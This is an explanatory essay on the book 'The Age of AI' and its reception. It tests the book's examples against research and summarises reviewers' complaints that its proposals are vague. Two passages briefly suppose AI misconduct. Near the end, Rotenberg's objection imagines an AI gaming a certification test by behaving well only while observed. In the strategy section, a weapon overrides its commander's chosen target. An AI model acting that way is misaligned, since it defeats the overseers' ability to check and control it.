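# "The Age of AI" by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher and Its Critical Reception

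## What the book and the Wall Street Journal essay argue

*The Age of AI: And Our Human Future* (2021) is a book on artificial intelligence (AI) by Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The book argues that machine learning, in which software improves at a task from data or practice instead of following rules that people wrote for it, is ending the primacy of human reason. They use this phrase for the assumption, which they trace to the Enlightenment, that human reasoning is the main way of discovering and explaining reality. They think that if this assumption fails, people will understand the world and themselves differently and will have to plan differently for war. They make the same case more briefly in *The Challenge of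 Being Human in the Age of AI*, an essay published in The Wall Street Journal at about the same time.

### Authors, origin and contents

Kissinger was 98 when the book came out and died two years later. He taught history and government at Harvard before serving Presidents Nixon and Ford as national security adviser (1969–75) and secretary of state (1973–77). Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and was then executive chairman of Google and its successor, Alphabet, until 2017. He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US advisory body that ended its work in October 2021. Huttenlocher worked on computer vision at Cornell University and the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, became founding dean of Cornell Tech in New York, and met Schmidt because the new school rented space in Google's building there, according to MIT's profile *Dan Huttenlocher ponders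 our human future in an age of artificial intelligence*. He is the first dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing and, according to the publisher's biography for the 2022 paperback of *The Age of AI*, a member of Amazon's board.

Kissinger distrusted Google before he took any interest in AI. In TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, an interview with him and Schmidt, he said he had once called the company a threat to civilisation because he thought it dangerous for a single firm to supply the public's information and adjust it to what people wanted or found plausible. AI came to his attention at a conference. TIME identifies it as the 2016 Bilderberg meeting, a private annual gathering of politicians and business leaders, though Kissinger's own account from 2018 implies a date of about 2015. He had meant to skip a talk on AI there. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and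 Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), he recalled that Schmidt, whom he did not know well, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in.

In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay for The Atlantic, Kissinger (2018) described a talk he heard about a computer program that would soon challenge the champions of Go, a board game of territory that is more complex than chess. The speaker insisted that nobody could have programmed the skill and that the machine had learned by playing innumerable games against itself. The program, AlphaGo, went on to defeat the world's best players. Kissinger wondered how history would be affected if machines acquired knowledge through their own processes and used it for purposes that people might have no category for.

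The book developed from the 2018 essay, in which Kissinger compared AI with the printing press, which had allowed the search for empirical knowledge to displace religious doctrine, and named three worries. AI might produce results that nobody intended because it lacks the context of its instructions, as when Tay, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation, became racist and inflammatory. It might reach the intended goal but change human thought in the process, as he believed AlphaGo had done with Go, which people had played partly to learn but the program played only to win. Or it might reach the goal and be unable to explain how. The third worry became central to the later argument.

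Schmidt, meanwhile, had set up seminars of four or five people that met every three or four weeks, and he and Kissinger later brought in Huttenlocher. The three first published together in August 2019, when The Atlantic ran *The Metamorphosis*. Huttenlocher told Newsweek that during the pandemic they met every Sunday for two or three hours, sometimes four, and the book came out of those conversations.

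Little, Brown published *The Age of AI* on 2 November 2021, at 272 pages. The library record for the paperback, *The age of AI* (2022), lists Schuyler Schouten as a contributor. V. Krishna Kumar, who thought the book suited readers who know little about AI, lists its seven chapter titles in his review. The first chapter, "Where We Are", is a survey. The second is a history of how people have explained the world, which goes back to ancient Greece and Rome and the rise of monotheism, according to Air University's review of *The Age of AI*. The third covers the technology from Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed a test for machine intelligence in 1950, to the present "and Beyond". The fourth is about global network platforms, the book's term for services such as Google Search, Facebook and TikTok that use AI to filter information for very many users. The last three cover security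 and world order, human identity, and the future.

### The essay, step by step

The Wall Street Journal essay was out by 3 November 2021, when the organisation Aging with Dignity (2021) posted a link to it. It opens with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's call for a "bill of rights" to protect Americans in a world that runs on AI. The concerns behind the call are that AI may violate privacy and reduce transparency, and that biased data will produce biased outcomes in medicine, policing, hiring and lending. The authors call these concerns well-founded, but turn to a change that they consider more fundamental.

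The essay also argues that for about 300 years people have treated reason, the ability to "investigate, understand and elaborate", as their primary means of explaining the world and, by explaining it, contributing to it. It claims that AI is now "obviating the primacy of human reason". AI investigates the world faster than people do and by different methods, some of which people do not understand.

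The Age of AI supports this claim with three examples. AlphaZero, a 2017 program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess without studying human games and played in a style that was not quite human. Halicin is an antibiotic that MIT researchers identified in 2020 with the help of a trained model. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, writes original text that, in the authors' view, meets Turing's standard. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021), in a review of the book, summarised that standard as the view that people should call a machine intelligent if they cannot distinguish its performance from a human's.

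The builders of each system had an ordinary aim, such as winning at chess or killing bacteria, but the authors argue that using AI for such an aim may have an unintended result: "uncovering previously imperceptible but potentially vital aspects of reality". This claim is central to the essay because it shifts the subject from useful tools to knowledge, and the authors then turn to people's view of themselves. The philosopher René Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" was the maxim of the Age of Reason, but the authors ask, "if AI 'thinks,' what are we?"

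They answer with more questions, each about a machine taking over a role that people had reserved for one another. They ask whether an AI that writes the year's best screenplay should win the Oscar, and whether the Nobel Peace Prize for an AI's diplomacy should go to the AI or to its inventors. A child who has an AI assistant may come to think of it as a friend, and the authors ask how that would affect the child's friendships and emotional growth. An AI in a nursing home could remind a resident to take her medicine, call paramedics if she falls and keep her company. The authors ask whether her family should then visit less often, and what the end of her life would feel like if she spent most of it talking to a machine. In the last case, an AI recommends an action in the confusion of battle that would cause damage or even casualties, and a commander has to decide whether to follow it.

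The authors think such questions are already pressing, because Google, Twitter and Facebook use AI to sort more information than their users or employees could. This sorting amounts to deciding what is important and, increasingly, what is true. They cite Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, who alleged that the company knew this filtering worsened misinformation and mental illness.

The essay ends by recommending that people study the philosophical implications of AI alongside the legal and practical ones, and that experts from medicine, agriculture, psychology, history and other fields join the developers and regulators. It argues that people should shape AI with human values, including dignity and moral agency, and avoid the extremes of deferring to it or resisting it. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher write that "the advancement of AI is inevitable, but its ultimate destination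 is not." They propose a US commission administered by the government and staffed by thinkers from many fields.

### The claim about knowledge

The book gives reasons where the essay mostly raises questions, and the claim about knowledge comes first because the other two depend on it. That claim starts from the premise that, in the Enlightenment, knowing something meant being able to give grounds for it that other people could follow and check. Kissinger told TIME that in the world he grew up in, each piece of evidence supports the others. With AI, he said, "you come up with a conclusion which is correct. But you don't know why."

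The next premise is that a trained AI works by a logic "that is nonhuman and, in many ways, inscrutable to humans", as the authors write in a passage that Kumar quotes. Their 2019 article in The Atlantic gives an everyday example. Drivers waiting at a traffic light tend to creep forward, and some driverless cars occasionally creep forward with them, although they were given no rule to do so. If the cars learned this, the authors ask, how did they do so, and for what purpose? They compare AI with the oracle at Delphi, which gave cryptic messages and left people to interpret them.

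The argument also needs the premise that some of AI's results lie beyond human reach, because an inscrutable method would matter little if people could have found the same results without it. The authors believe that AI can reach parts of reality that people have not known before and, in another phrase that Kumar quotes, "may never directly know". Their standard example is the drug halicin. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt presented it as a collaboration between biologists and computer scientists that no single person could have managed. Kissinger interrupted, "But they didn't know why." He said that the researchers knew the drug worked and could not have arrived at it without the machine, and he called this a different evolution of thinking from that of the Enlightenment.

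If all of this holds, there is now a second source of knowledge about the world, whose findings people can use and test but cannot always explain. In *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, a discussion of the book for Noema Magazine, Nathan Gardels quotes the authors' conclusion that the human mind is no longer the only navigator of reality and may not even be the main one. The authors compare this change with the shift from medieval explanations based on divine will to modern ones based on reason and experiment. Kissinger expected the new transition to go faster. The authors also thought there was little time to study it, and wrote that they had tried to consider AI's implications "while it remains within the realm of human understanding". The political analyst Ian Bremmer called that line almost haunting when he read it to Schmidt in GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls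 us*.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher later made the point more sharply in a Wall Street Journal essay, *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, which describes a gap that the new technology opens between human knowledge and human understanding.

### The claim about identity

Kissinger told Newsweek that since the Enlightenment, people have put their abilities to investigate, understand and explain at the centre of how they see themselves. AI now carries out the same processes in a different way. It studies games and devises new ways to win them, and it studies compounds and finds new treatments. People who defined themselves by reason therefore have to redefine their role, because they now share with machines the ability that was supposed to set humans apart.

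The argument requires only that machines do the work from which people drew their sense of importance, whether or not the machines are conscious. Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that the authors had decided not to explore whether AI systems are conscious, and in 2019 the three had written that AI does not engage in self-reflection. Air University's reviewer, Major Donald Williams Jr. of the US Air Force, read the authors as saying that earlier inventions changed how people performed tasks, whereas AI changes how people see themselves as contributors to society.

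A second argument reaches the same conclusion from daily life. People form their sense of who they are in the company of others, and some of that company will be artificial. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher noted in The Atlantic that people already name their robot vacuum cleaners and attribute intentions to them, and that many lonely old people treat digital assistants as friends. As such devices learn their owners' preferences, they will become more intimate, and people may develop feelings for them that the devices cannot return. They thought that in many parts of the world a digital companion might one day replace parents, friends and teachers as a child's main source of conversation and knowledge. They expected cultures to differ, and suggested that Japan, with its ageing population and a Shinto tradition that inanimate things can have spirits, might accept AI companions more readily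 than the West.

Schmidt also worried about dependence. He told TIME that there is already more information than people can absorb, so a reporter or a chemist will need an AI assistant to pick out what matters. Anyone who relies on such an assistant hands over some of their judgement, so it is important to know who controls the assistant and what its biases are.

*The Age of AI* does not conclude that people are becoming redundant. Schmidt told Newsweek that people could resist AI, defer to it or work with it as a partner, and he recommended partnership so that they could shape it with their values. Huttenlocher added that AI raises existential questions which "need not be existential crises".

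### The claim about strategy

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making its consequences clear to a rival in advance. The authors argue that it worked during the Cold War because each side could see roughly what weapons the other had and could predict, at least in part, how the other would act. Nuclear technology "was large and could be counted", as Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations, and arms-control agreements included monitoring, partly to prevent a false signal from setting off a catastrophe. Each side could also assume that a rational government would not choose its own destruction.

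AI makes it harder for states to see each other's military capabilities. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show how good a program is. States may develop weapons and tactics secretly through simulation. The authors argued in The Atlantic that a rival's ignorance of them then becomes an advantage in itself, which a government would lose by disclosing them in negotiations. This undermines arms control, which depends on disclosure. Even a government with good intelligence would struggle to say who is ahead. In a passage that Gardels quotes, the authors ask when a lead no longer improves a system's performance, and how much inferiority would still matter in a crisis in which both sides used their full capabilities.

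AI also makes weapons less predictable, because a system whose reasoning nobody can follow may surprise its owner as well as its enemy. Kissinger gave TIME the example of a commander who orders an attack on target A, while the weapon calculates that something else meets the criteria even better. Nobody has tested such weapons in a large operation, so nobody knows what will happen when AI fighter planes on both sides meet. The situation reminded Kissinger of 1914, when the powers had tuned their mobilisation plans so finely that none could stop without putting itself at a disadvantage.

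Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher conclude that AI makes deterrence less reliable. A government that cannot measure a rival's strength or predict its behaviour may prepare for the worst, and in a crisis it may be tempted to strike first out of fear. Speed adds to the danger, because a cyberattack might leave people no time to deliberate.

This is why the authors distinguish AI-enabled weapons from autonomous ones. With an AI-enabled weapon, software helps people fight and may find targets or guide a missile, but a person decides whether to use lethal force. An autonomous weapon makes that decision without a person. The authors accept the first kind and fear the second, above all where nuclear or other irreversible decisions are at stake. Schmidt's usual example was a system that launches because its own analysis, which might be wrong, indicates an incoming attack. Kissinger told TIME that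 if an attack can outrun the human brain, a defender has reason to make the response automatic, but not so automatic that it can "act on a judgment you might not make". The book's position, in a sentence Gardels quotes, is that "defenses will have to be automated without ceding the essential element of human control".

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher want both military development and restraint. They hold that nobody can stop AI, and they wrote in 2019 that attempts to halt it would "cede the future" to others who were bolder. In December 2021, Schmidt described China as a technological peer of the United States, no longer a near-peer. On this view, a country that gave up military AI by itself would be no safer. But if each side builds without knowing what the other is building, both become more exposed to accident and panic, however strong they are. Restraint therefore has to be mutual,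 and before a crisis, rivals have to discuss their doctrines and ways to keep decisions at a human pace. Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that a government that warns its adversary about a danger may teach the adversary something it had not yet developed, but he still thought the conversation urgent. Schmidt did too, because the strategists of the 1950s had worked out their doctrines only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he wanted this discussion to come before a disaster.

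### How the argument changed after 2018

Much of the 2021 argument was already in Kissinger's 2018 essay, including AlphaZero, the end of an age that began with printing, and the commission, which he then imagined as a presidential commission of "eminent thinkers". The 2018 essay was darker, and in it Kissinger wondered whether human history might go the way of the Incas, who had faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. He wrote that AI "establishes its own objectives" and is "inherently unstable". But a year later, he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote in The Atlantic that AI has no "independently developed intent or goals" and is neither malicious nor kind.

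The account of what the machines do also changed. In 2018 Kissinger suspected that "artificial intelligence" was a misnomer for "unprecedented memorization and computation", and he feared that people who treated a mathematical process as thought would lose their own capacity for thinking. By 2021 Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher were describing the same kind of process as a way to uncover parts of reality, with new medicines among the benefits. They kept the fear that people would lose the habit of reflection, but treated it as one risk to manage. Kissinger ended the earlier essay by warning that people might discover they had started too late, while the later essay leaves the outcome open.

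Co-authorship probably accounts for some of this. The three admitted in 2019 that they differed in how optimistic they were. When the Council on Foreign Relations' moderator asked Kissinger in December 2021 whether AI was mainly a force for good or a cause for worry, he replied that it was both. Huttenlocher has since put more emphasis on human reason. At EmTech AI (2026), a technology conference, he said that human reason and human intelligence were "more important today in the age of AI than it's ever been", because the best results come from pairing two different forms of intelligence. He also said that he would change very little in the book except to add examples.

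## The three AI systems the argument rests on

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher infer from AlphaZero, halicin and GPT-3 that AI is uncovering parts of reality that people could not perceive before. In *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, published in The Nation in December 2021, the journalist Doug Henwood wrote that the book, like their talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, "largely accepted the breathless claims of AI promoters as fact". Readers can use the original papers on AlphaZero and halicin, and later experiments with language models, to check what each system did and how much follows from it.

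### AlphaZero

Chess programs before AlphaZero relied on knowledge that people had written into them. Stockfish, which won the 2016 championship for chess engines, scored each position by features that strong players and programmers had chosen, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. It searched tens of millions of positions a second for the best line. AlphaZero started with only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned by self-play, playing both sides of every game.

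AlphaZero has a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings change during training. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At first both are random. To choose a move, the program tries out many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried, and then plays one of the moves it has explored most. When the game ends, the rules supply the actual result, z. Training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

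(z − v)² − π · log p

Here π is the share of the search that went to each move. The first term shrinks as the forecasts improve, and the second shrinks as the network's probabilities approach π. (The full formula has another term, which keeps the settings from growing too large.) Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first guesses. The network learns from the search's choices, so the next search starts from better guesses.

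After four hours of this training on more than 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, AlphaZero was playing better than Stockfish. In a 100-game match between the two in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

Chess programmers disputed the conditions of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the result "not particularly meaningful" in a statement to Chess.com that a Lichess user copied into rajma420's forum thread *AlphaZero is a hoax*. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not spend extra time on moments it recognised as critical. A critic quoted in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) pointed out that most competitions instead give each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game. The version of Stockfish was also a year old, and it had too little memory for the number of processor threads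 it was running. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also thought the "four hours" figure for AlphaZero's training was misleading, given how much hardware DeepMind had used.

DeepMind answered with a longer match. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported the results in the journal Science in December 2018. The programs played 1,000 games at three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the same number of processor cores as in its championship. Draws rose from 72 to 84 per cent, much as Romstad had expected, but AlphaZero still won 155 games and lost only 6. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings, and it won even with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. According to chess24, a chess news site, critics of the first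 match had never doubted the scientific achievement.

The authors are therefore right that a program learned chess without human games and beat the leading engine. They are less convincing about its style, which the essay calls "not-quite-human". They cite Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, as saying that AlphaZero shook chess "to its roots". But DeepMind's own announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), also quotes Kasparov as pleased that it had a dynamic style "much like my own". The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had analysed thousands of its games with Natasha Regan, saw in them a "very human sense of consistent purpose". AlphaZero had also rediscovered the 12 most popular human openings during training. Its originality lay largely in giving less weight than people do to the value of the pieces, and it would sacrifice some early for an advantage that came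 much later.

### Halicin

An antibiotic is a better example for the book's argument than a game, because it concerns the natural world. In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (2020), Stokes, Yang and colleagues first tested 2,335 different compounds in the laboratory on the bacterium *E. coli*. The compounds came from a library of approved drugs and a set of 800 natural products. The researchers counted a compound as active if it cut growth by at least 80 per cent, and 120 samples did.

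The researchers used these results to train a neural network that represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. The network repeatedly passes information between neighbouring bonds to build a numerical description of the whole molecule, which it uses to calculate the probability that the molecule will stop *E. coli* from growing. In tests on molecules outside its training data, it ranked an active molecule above an inactive one about 90 per cent of the time.

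They then applied the network to the Drug Repurposing Hub, a library of 6,111 compounds that scientists had investigated as treatments for human diseases. They tested the 99 highest-scoring compounds that were not in the training data, and 51 stopped the bacteria from growing. Only two of the 63 lowest-scoring compounds did.

Stokes and colleagues set the criteria for choosing among the 51 themselves. They wanted a compound already in preclinical or clinical study, with a structure unlike those in the training data and low toxicity according to a second model. SU3327, an experimental diabetes drug that the network had ranked only 89th, was the one compound that met all three criteria. They renamed it halicin.

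Halicin killed the tuberculosis bacterium and inhibited many drug-resistant hospital strains, though it did not work against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. *E. coli* developed no resistance to it in 30 days. The team also treated mice whose wounds carried a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that the usual antibiotics could not kill. After a day, five of the six mice had no detectable bacteria. In another test, halicin cleared the gut infection *Clostridioides difficile* within four days in all four mice that received it. These results were promising, but they came from very few animals. Halicin is not an approved medicine, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics*, a 2026 review, still describes it as a candidate.

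The Wall Street Journal essay gives a more dramatic account, in which the researchers told AI "to compute beyond human capacity, modeling millions of compounds in days". This confuses the discovery of halicin with a later search, as does the 2026 review. After finding halicin, the team retrained the network and ran it on 107 million molecules in four days, then tested 23 of them and found eight that worked. The essay also reports the researchers as saying that halicin would have been "prohibitively expensive" to discover by traditional means, which the authors take to mean impossible. MIT News quotes those words from Regina Barzilay, a senior author of the study, but she was talking about exploring "large chemical spaces". The library that contained halicin had only 6,111 compounds. The team had just tested more than 2,000 in the laboratory, and conventional screens can cover hundreds of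 thousands. Someone could have found halicin by testing the whole library, but nobody had, and the network's predictions showed the researchers which compounds to test first.

Kissinger's objection that "they didn't know why" also needs qualifying. The network's output doesn't explain why a molecule should kill bacteria, so in the paper that announced halicin, Stokes and colleagues also investigated how it works. They found that halicin made *E. coli*'s genes for movement less active, which suggested a problem at the cell membrane. Experiments with acidity and a fluorescent dye then indicated that halicin collapses the difference in acidity across the membrane, part of the energy gradient that bacteria need to survive. The researchers did not explain why the network gave halicin a high score, but they used high scores only to choose which compounds to test, and 48 of the top 99 failed.

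### GPT-3 and Turing's standard

GPT-3 writes by predicting the next word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for each candidate given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In training, it made such predictions on an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the internet, and its network was adjusted when they were poor.

The essay cites no test for its claim that GPT-3 meets Turing's standard. Turing's game is harder than producing a plausible passage, because an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and has to decide which is which.

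Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have since run several controlled versions of the Turing test. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they found that GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, passed as human in 20 per cent of games. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, did so in 22 per cent, and real people in 66 per cent. GPT-3 was not tested, but since its successor did no better than ELIZA, the 2021 claim was very probably wrong.

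Later models did much better. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants talked to either a person or a machine for five minutes. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for people. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first clear pass in Turing's original format, with a person and a machine side by side. The study recruited 126 students and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73 per cent of the time.

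This result depended on GPT-4.5's instructions, which told it to act as an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture, wrote mostly in replies of under five words and did not have "expansive world knowledge". When it was told only to convince the interrogator that it was human, its score fell to 36 per cent. GPT-4o, given the same basic instruction, scored 21 per cent, slightly below ELIZA. Most interrogators made small talk, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. Those who chose a witness as the human because it did *not* know something were among the most accurate. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and intelligence only indirectly.

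Even a system that passes the test is poor evidence that AI perceives what people cannot, because it passes by resembling people and sometimes by withholding information it could give. The test is more relevant to the book's claim about identity. Jones and Bergen expect that such systems could stand in for strangers, friends and romantic partners without anyone noticing, and a similar concern about artificial companions appears in the book.

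### Henwood's objections

Henwood argued that skill at chess or Go might reveal more about those games than about AI. Their rules are complex but their scope is narrow, and he considered them trivial compared with driving a car. DeepMind's researchers had conceded much of this in 2018, when they wrote that AI systems highly skilled at one task often fail if the task changes slightly. AlphaZero needed separate training for each game. Henwood's argument about games does not apply to halicin, which he never mentions.

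He was also right about how people presented GPT-3. The Guardian published an article under its name, but the program had produced eight versions, and editors combined the best parts of each. Readers did not see the rest, nor the silly, false and racist answers that GPT-3 often gave. By 2025 the models in Jones and Bergen's experiment were answering strangers live, without an editor. People had still written the persona the models used, however, and picked it because it did best in earlier trials.

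Henwood described a CNN reporter who had to stop a driverless Tesla from steering into an oncoming delivery truck in Brooklyn, and an Uber test car that had killed a pedestrian in Arizona three years earlier. He thought these cases fit the usual history of AI, in which a few successes promise a vast payoff that "never quite arrives". His criticism was fair to Tesla's system at the time but too sweeping as a forecast. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, already carried passengers around the suburbs of Phoenix without a driver in 2021, and has since opened the service in San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Its cars drive only in areas the company has prepared for them, and driving anywhere a person can is still a harder problem.

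Henwood ended with a line from Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, who wrote that GPT-3 was as intelligent, conscious and perceptive "as an old typewriter". The comparison mixes what a system experiences with what it can do. These experiments give no evidence about whether language models are conscious, and Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had set that question aside. The line already understated GPT-3's abilities, since a typewriter cannot continue a paragraph, and it does not fit the models of 2026 at all.

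### Unexplained so far or beyond explanation

The essay claims that AI perceives some aspects of the world "in ways we don't understand". This could mean that nobody has explained them yet, which is true of much at the edge of any science, or that people cannot understand them. The claim about human reason depends on something closer to the second meaning.

AlphaZero offers a way to test the difference. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for internal patterns that corresponded to plans in its play. They kept those that carried information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. They turned these patterns into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. The players solved a set of puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's calculations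 for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to that square. In one line of play, White can then come out ahead with a queen sacrifice that would lose without that weakness. The grandmaster who studied this idea solved none of the four puzzles about it beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards.

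All four players improved. Converted from percentages, one player's score rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, two others' rose from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5 out of 12, and the last player's rose from 6 to 7 out of 16. These numbers are small, there was no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's calculations, and a correct answer meant only that the player chose AlphaZero's move. One player seems not to have learned one of the ideas at all. Schut and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Their method supports this for only some of that knowledge, because they had selected ideas that looked teachable.

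A stronger case for the book's argument came from mathematics in 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long, which would take more than six months to read at a line a second without a break. It was written in Lean, a language that allows a computer to check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

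Kissinger's remark about a correct conclusion that nobody can explain fits this case better than it fit halicin. Mathematicians knew that the result was true before they could have followed the whole argument. Such gaps existed before AI. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem by checking more cases than people could reasonably check by hand. The gap also need not last. A 76,000-line version of the new proof appeared five days later, and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks had confirmed both it and the longer original. Both versions also meet the Enlightenment standard that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher think is failing, because others can inspect their grounds step by step, even if a machine does most of the inspecting.

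In mathematics, people can rely on a result they do not yet understand because they can check it independently. Similarly, a chess program's play can be checked against the result of the game, and Stokes and colleagues could test their model's predictions in bacteria and mice. The essay's commander has no such check in the middle of a battle. The authors' worry about reasoning that people cannot follow is strongest in situations like this, but none of their three examples comes from one.

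## What reviewers found in the text

Most reviewers of *The Age of AI* looked for rules for using AI in war and in ordinary life, and several thought the book lacked them. A commander who cannot check an AI's advice during a battle depends on rules made beforehand.

### Vagueness

In his New York Times review, *A Robot Wrote This Book Review* (2021), the technology columnist Kevin Roose called the book "cursory and shallow in places" and many of its recommendations "puzzlingly vague". The chapter on security concludes that nations "must make urgent decisions" about what is compatible with human dignity and moral agency, but Roose found no guidance on what to decide. A short section on TikTok ends with the remark that "more complex geopolitical and regulatory riddles await us". The authors also propose restricting the use of AI to develop biological weapons, but they don't explain how to restrict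 it or who might obstruct the effort.

Roose had GPT-3 write part of his review by pasting his opening paragraphs into Sudowrite, a writing program that used the model, and asking it to continue. One attempt got stuck in a loop about "a book on a nook, which is a book on a book", and another listed technology companies. After a few tries, the program produced fluent paragraphs that called the book "bold" and a "go-to guide", admired its scope and described the authors as "clear-eyed" about how dictators could use AI to monitor citizens. The program was working from Roose's opening, not the book, and its praise would fit almost any survey of AI. GPT-3 also wrote the ending, which expressed a wish that someone would write "a comprehensive survey text on AI". Roose thought some of the fluent paragraphs were better than he could have written, and took them as support for the authors' point that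 clumsy systems were improving fast.

The Economist's *Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt take on AI* (2021) was kinder overall but found the chapter on global network platforms "alternately banal, over-abstract and mealy-mouthed". It also criticised the authors for calling for a "partnership" between people and machines without explaining how to achieve one. It asked who should take the controls if a surgical robot or an AI co-pilot meets an emergency.

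The book's last chapter, "AI and the Future", goes a little further than this suggests. The authors would defer to a program that finds breast cancer earlier and more accurately than a person can, treat a driverless car as pilots treat an autopilot, and set strict limits in war. But for emergencies in aircraft and cars, they only ask whether the AI or the human should give way, and say that people will have to "chart a course" for each application. They open their discussion of international order with five questions in a row, including whether small nations will object and whether mediation has any hope of success, then move on to another subject without answering them.

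Joseph Nye, who admired the book, made the same complaint. His review for Project Syndicate praised its "lucidity and wisdom" but wished the authors "had taken us further in suggesting solutions". John Sutherlin, a political scientist who reviewed it for the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly in January 2023, was less patient, calling its description of the issue "nebulous" and saying it would have been more relevant 15 years earlier. He responded "How?" to the authors' statement that governments, universities and companies "should aim to establish limits".

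Sutherlin's quotation omits the start of the sentence, which says that "reasoned discussion and negotiation" among these groups should produce the limits. The authors therefore name a method, but they do not specify the limits, so his question stands. He was also wrong to credit them with the view that GPT-3 was close to consciousness, since the last chapter states that AI has no awareness.

### What the recommendations specify

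Readers can judge the charge of vagueness more easily by looking at the book's main proposals. A workable proposal would specify who should act, by what means, and how others could check that they had done so.

"The Age of AI" proposes a national commission made up of "a small group of respected figures" from government, business and academia. The commission would keep the United States competitive in AI and raise awareness of the technology's cultural effects. The book does not specify who would appoint the members, what powers they would have or whom they would report to. The commission would issue no rules, so compliance is hardly an issue. Its two tasks could also conflict, since a country trying to stay ahead has a reason to put off awkward questions about the technology's effects on people.

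Certification and auditing are closer to a working policy. *The Age of AI* proposes that societies allow AI into important systems only after its creators have shown through tests that it is reliable. In a sentence Nye quotes, the book calls for "professional certification, compliance monitoring, and oversight programs", and for the expertise to carry out audits. An AI is auditable, in the book's sense, if people can check and correct both its processes and its conclusions. But the last chapter leaves the question "Who should regulate it?" unanswered.

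Marc Rotenberg, a specialist in technology law, doubted that testing would work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* (2021), a review for Issues in Science and Technology, he recalled that Volkswagen had programmed cars to meet emissions limits only during tests, and that Uber had used data from its app to avoid officials. A sophisticated AI with access to records of past enforcement might evade a licensing test in the same way. This is a good reason not to rely on a single test before release. It is a weaker objection to the book's call for continued monitoring, though the book does not describe how monitoring would detect a system that behaved well only under observation.

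The proposal on biological weapons is the least developed. Roose was right that it lacks a mechanism, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows why one matters. The convention already bans developing such weapons by any means, but it has no inspection system. A further promise not to use AI would be equally hard to check. It would also need to cover private laboratories and software companies, which do not sign treaties.

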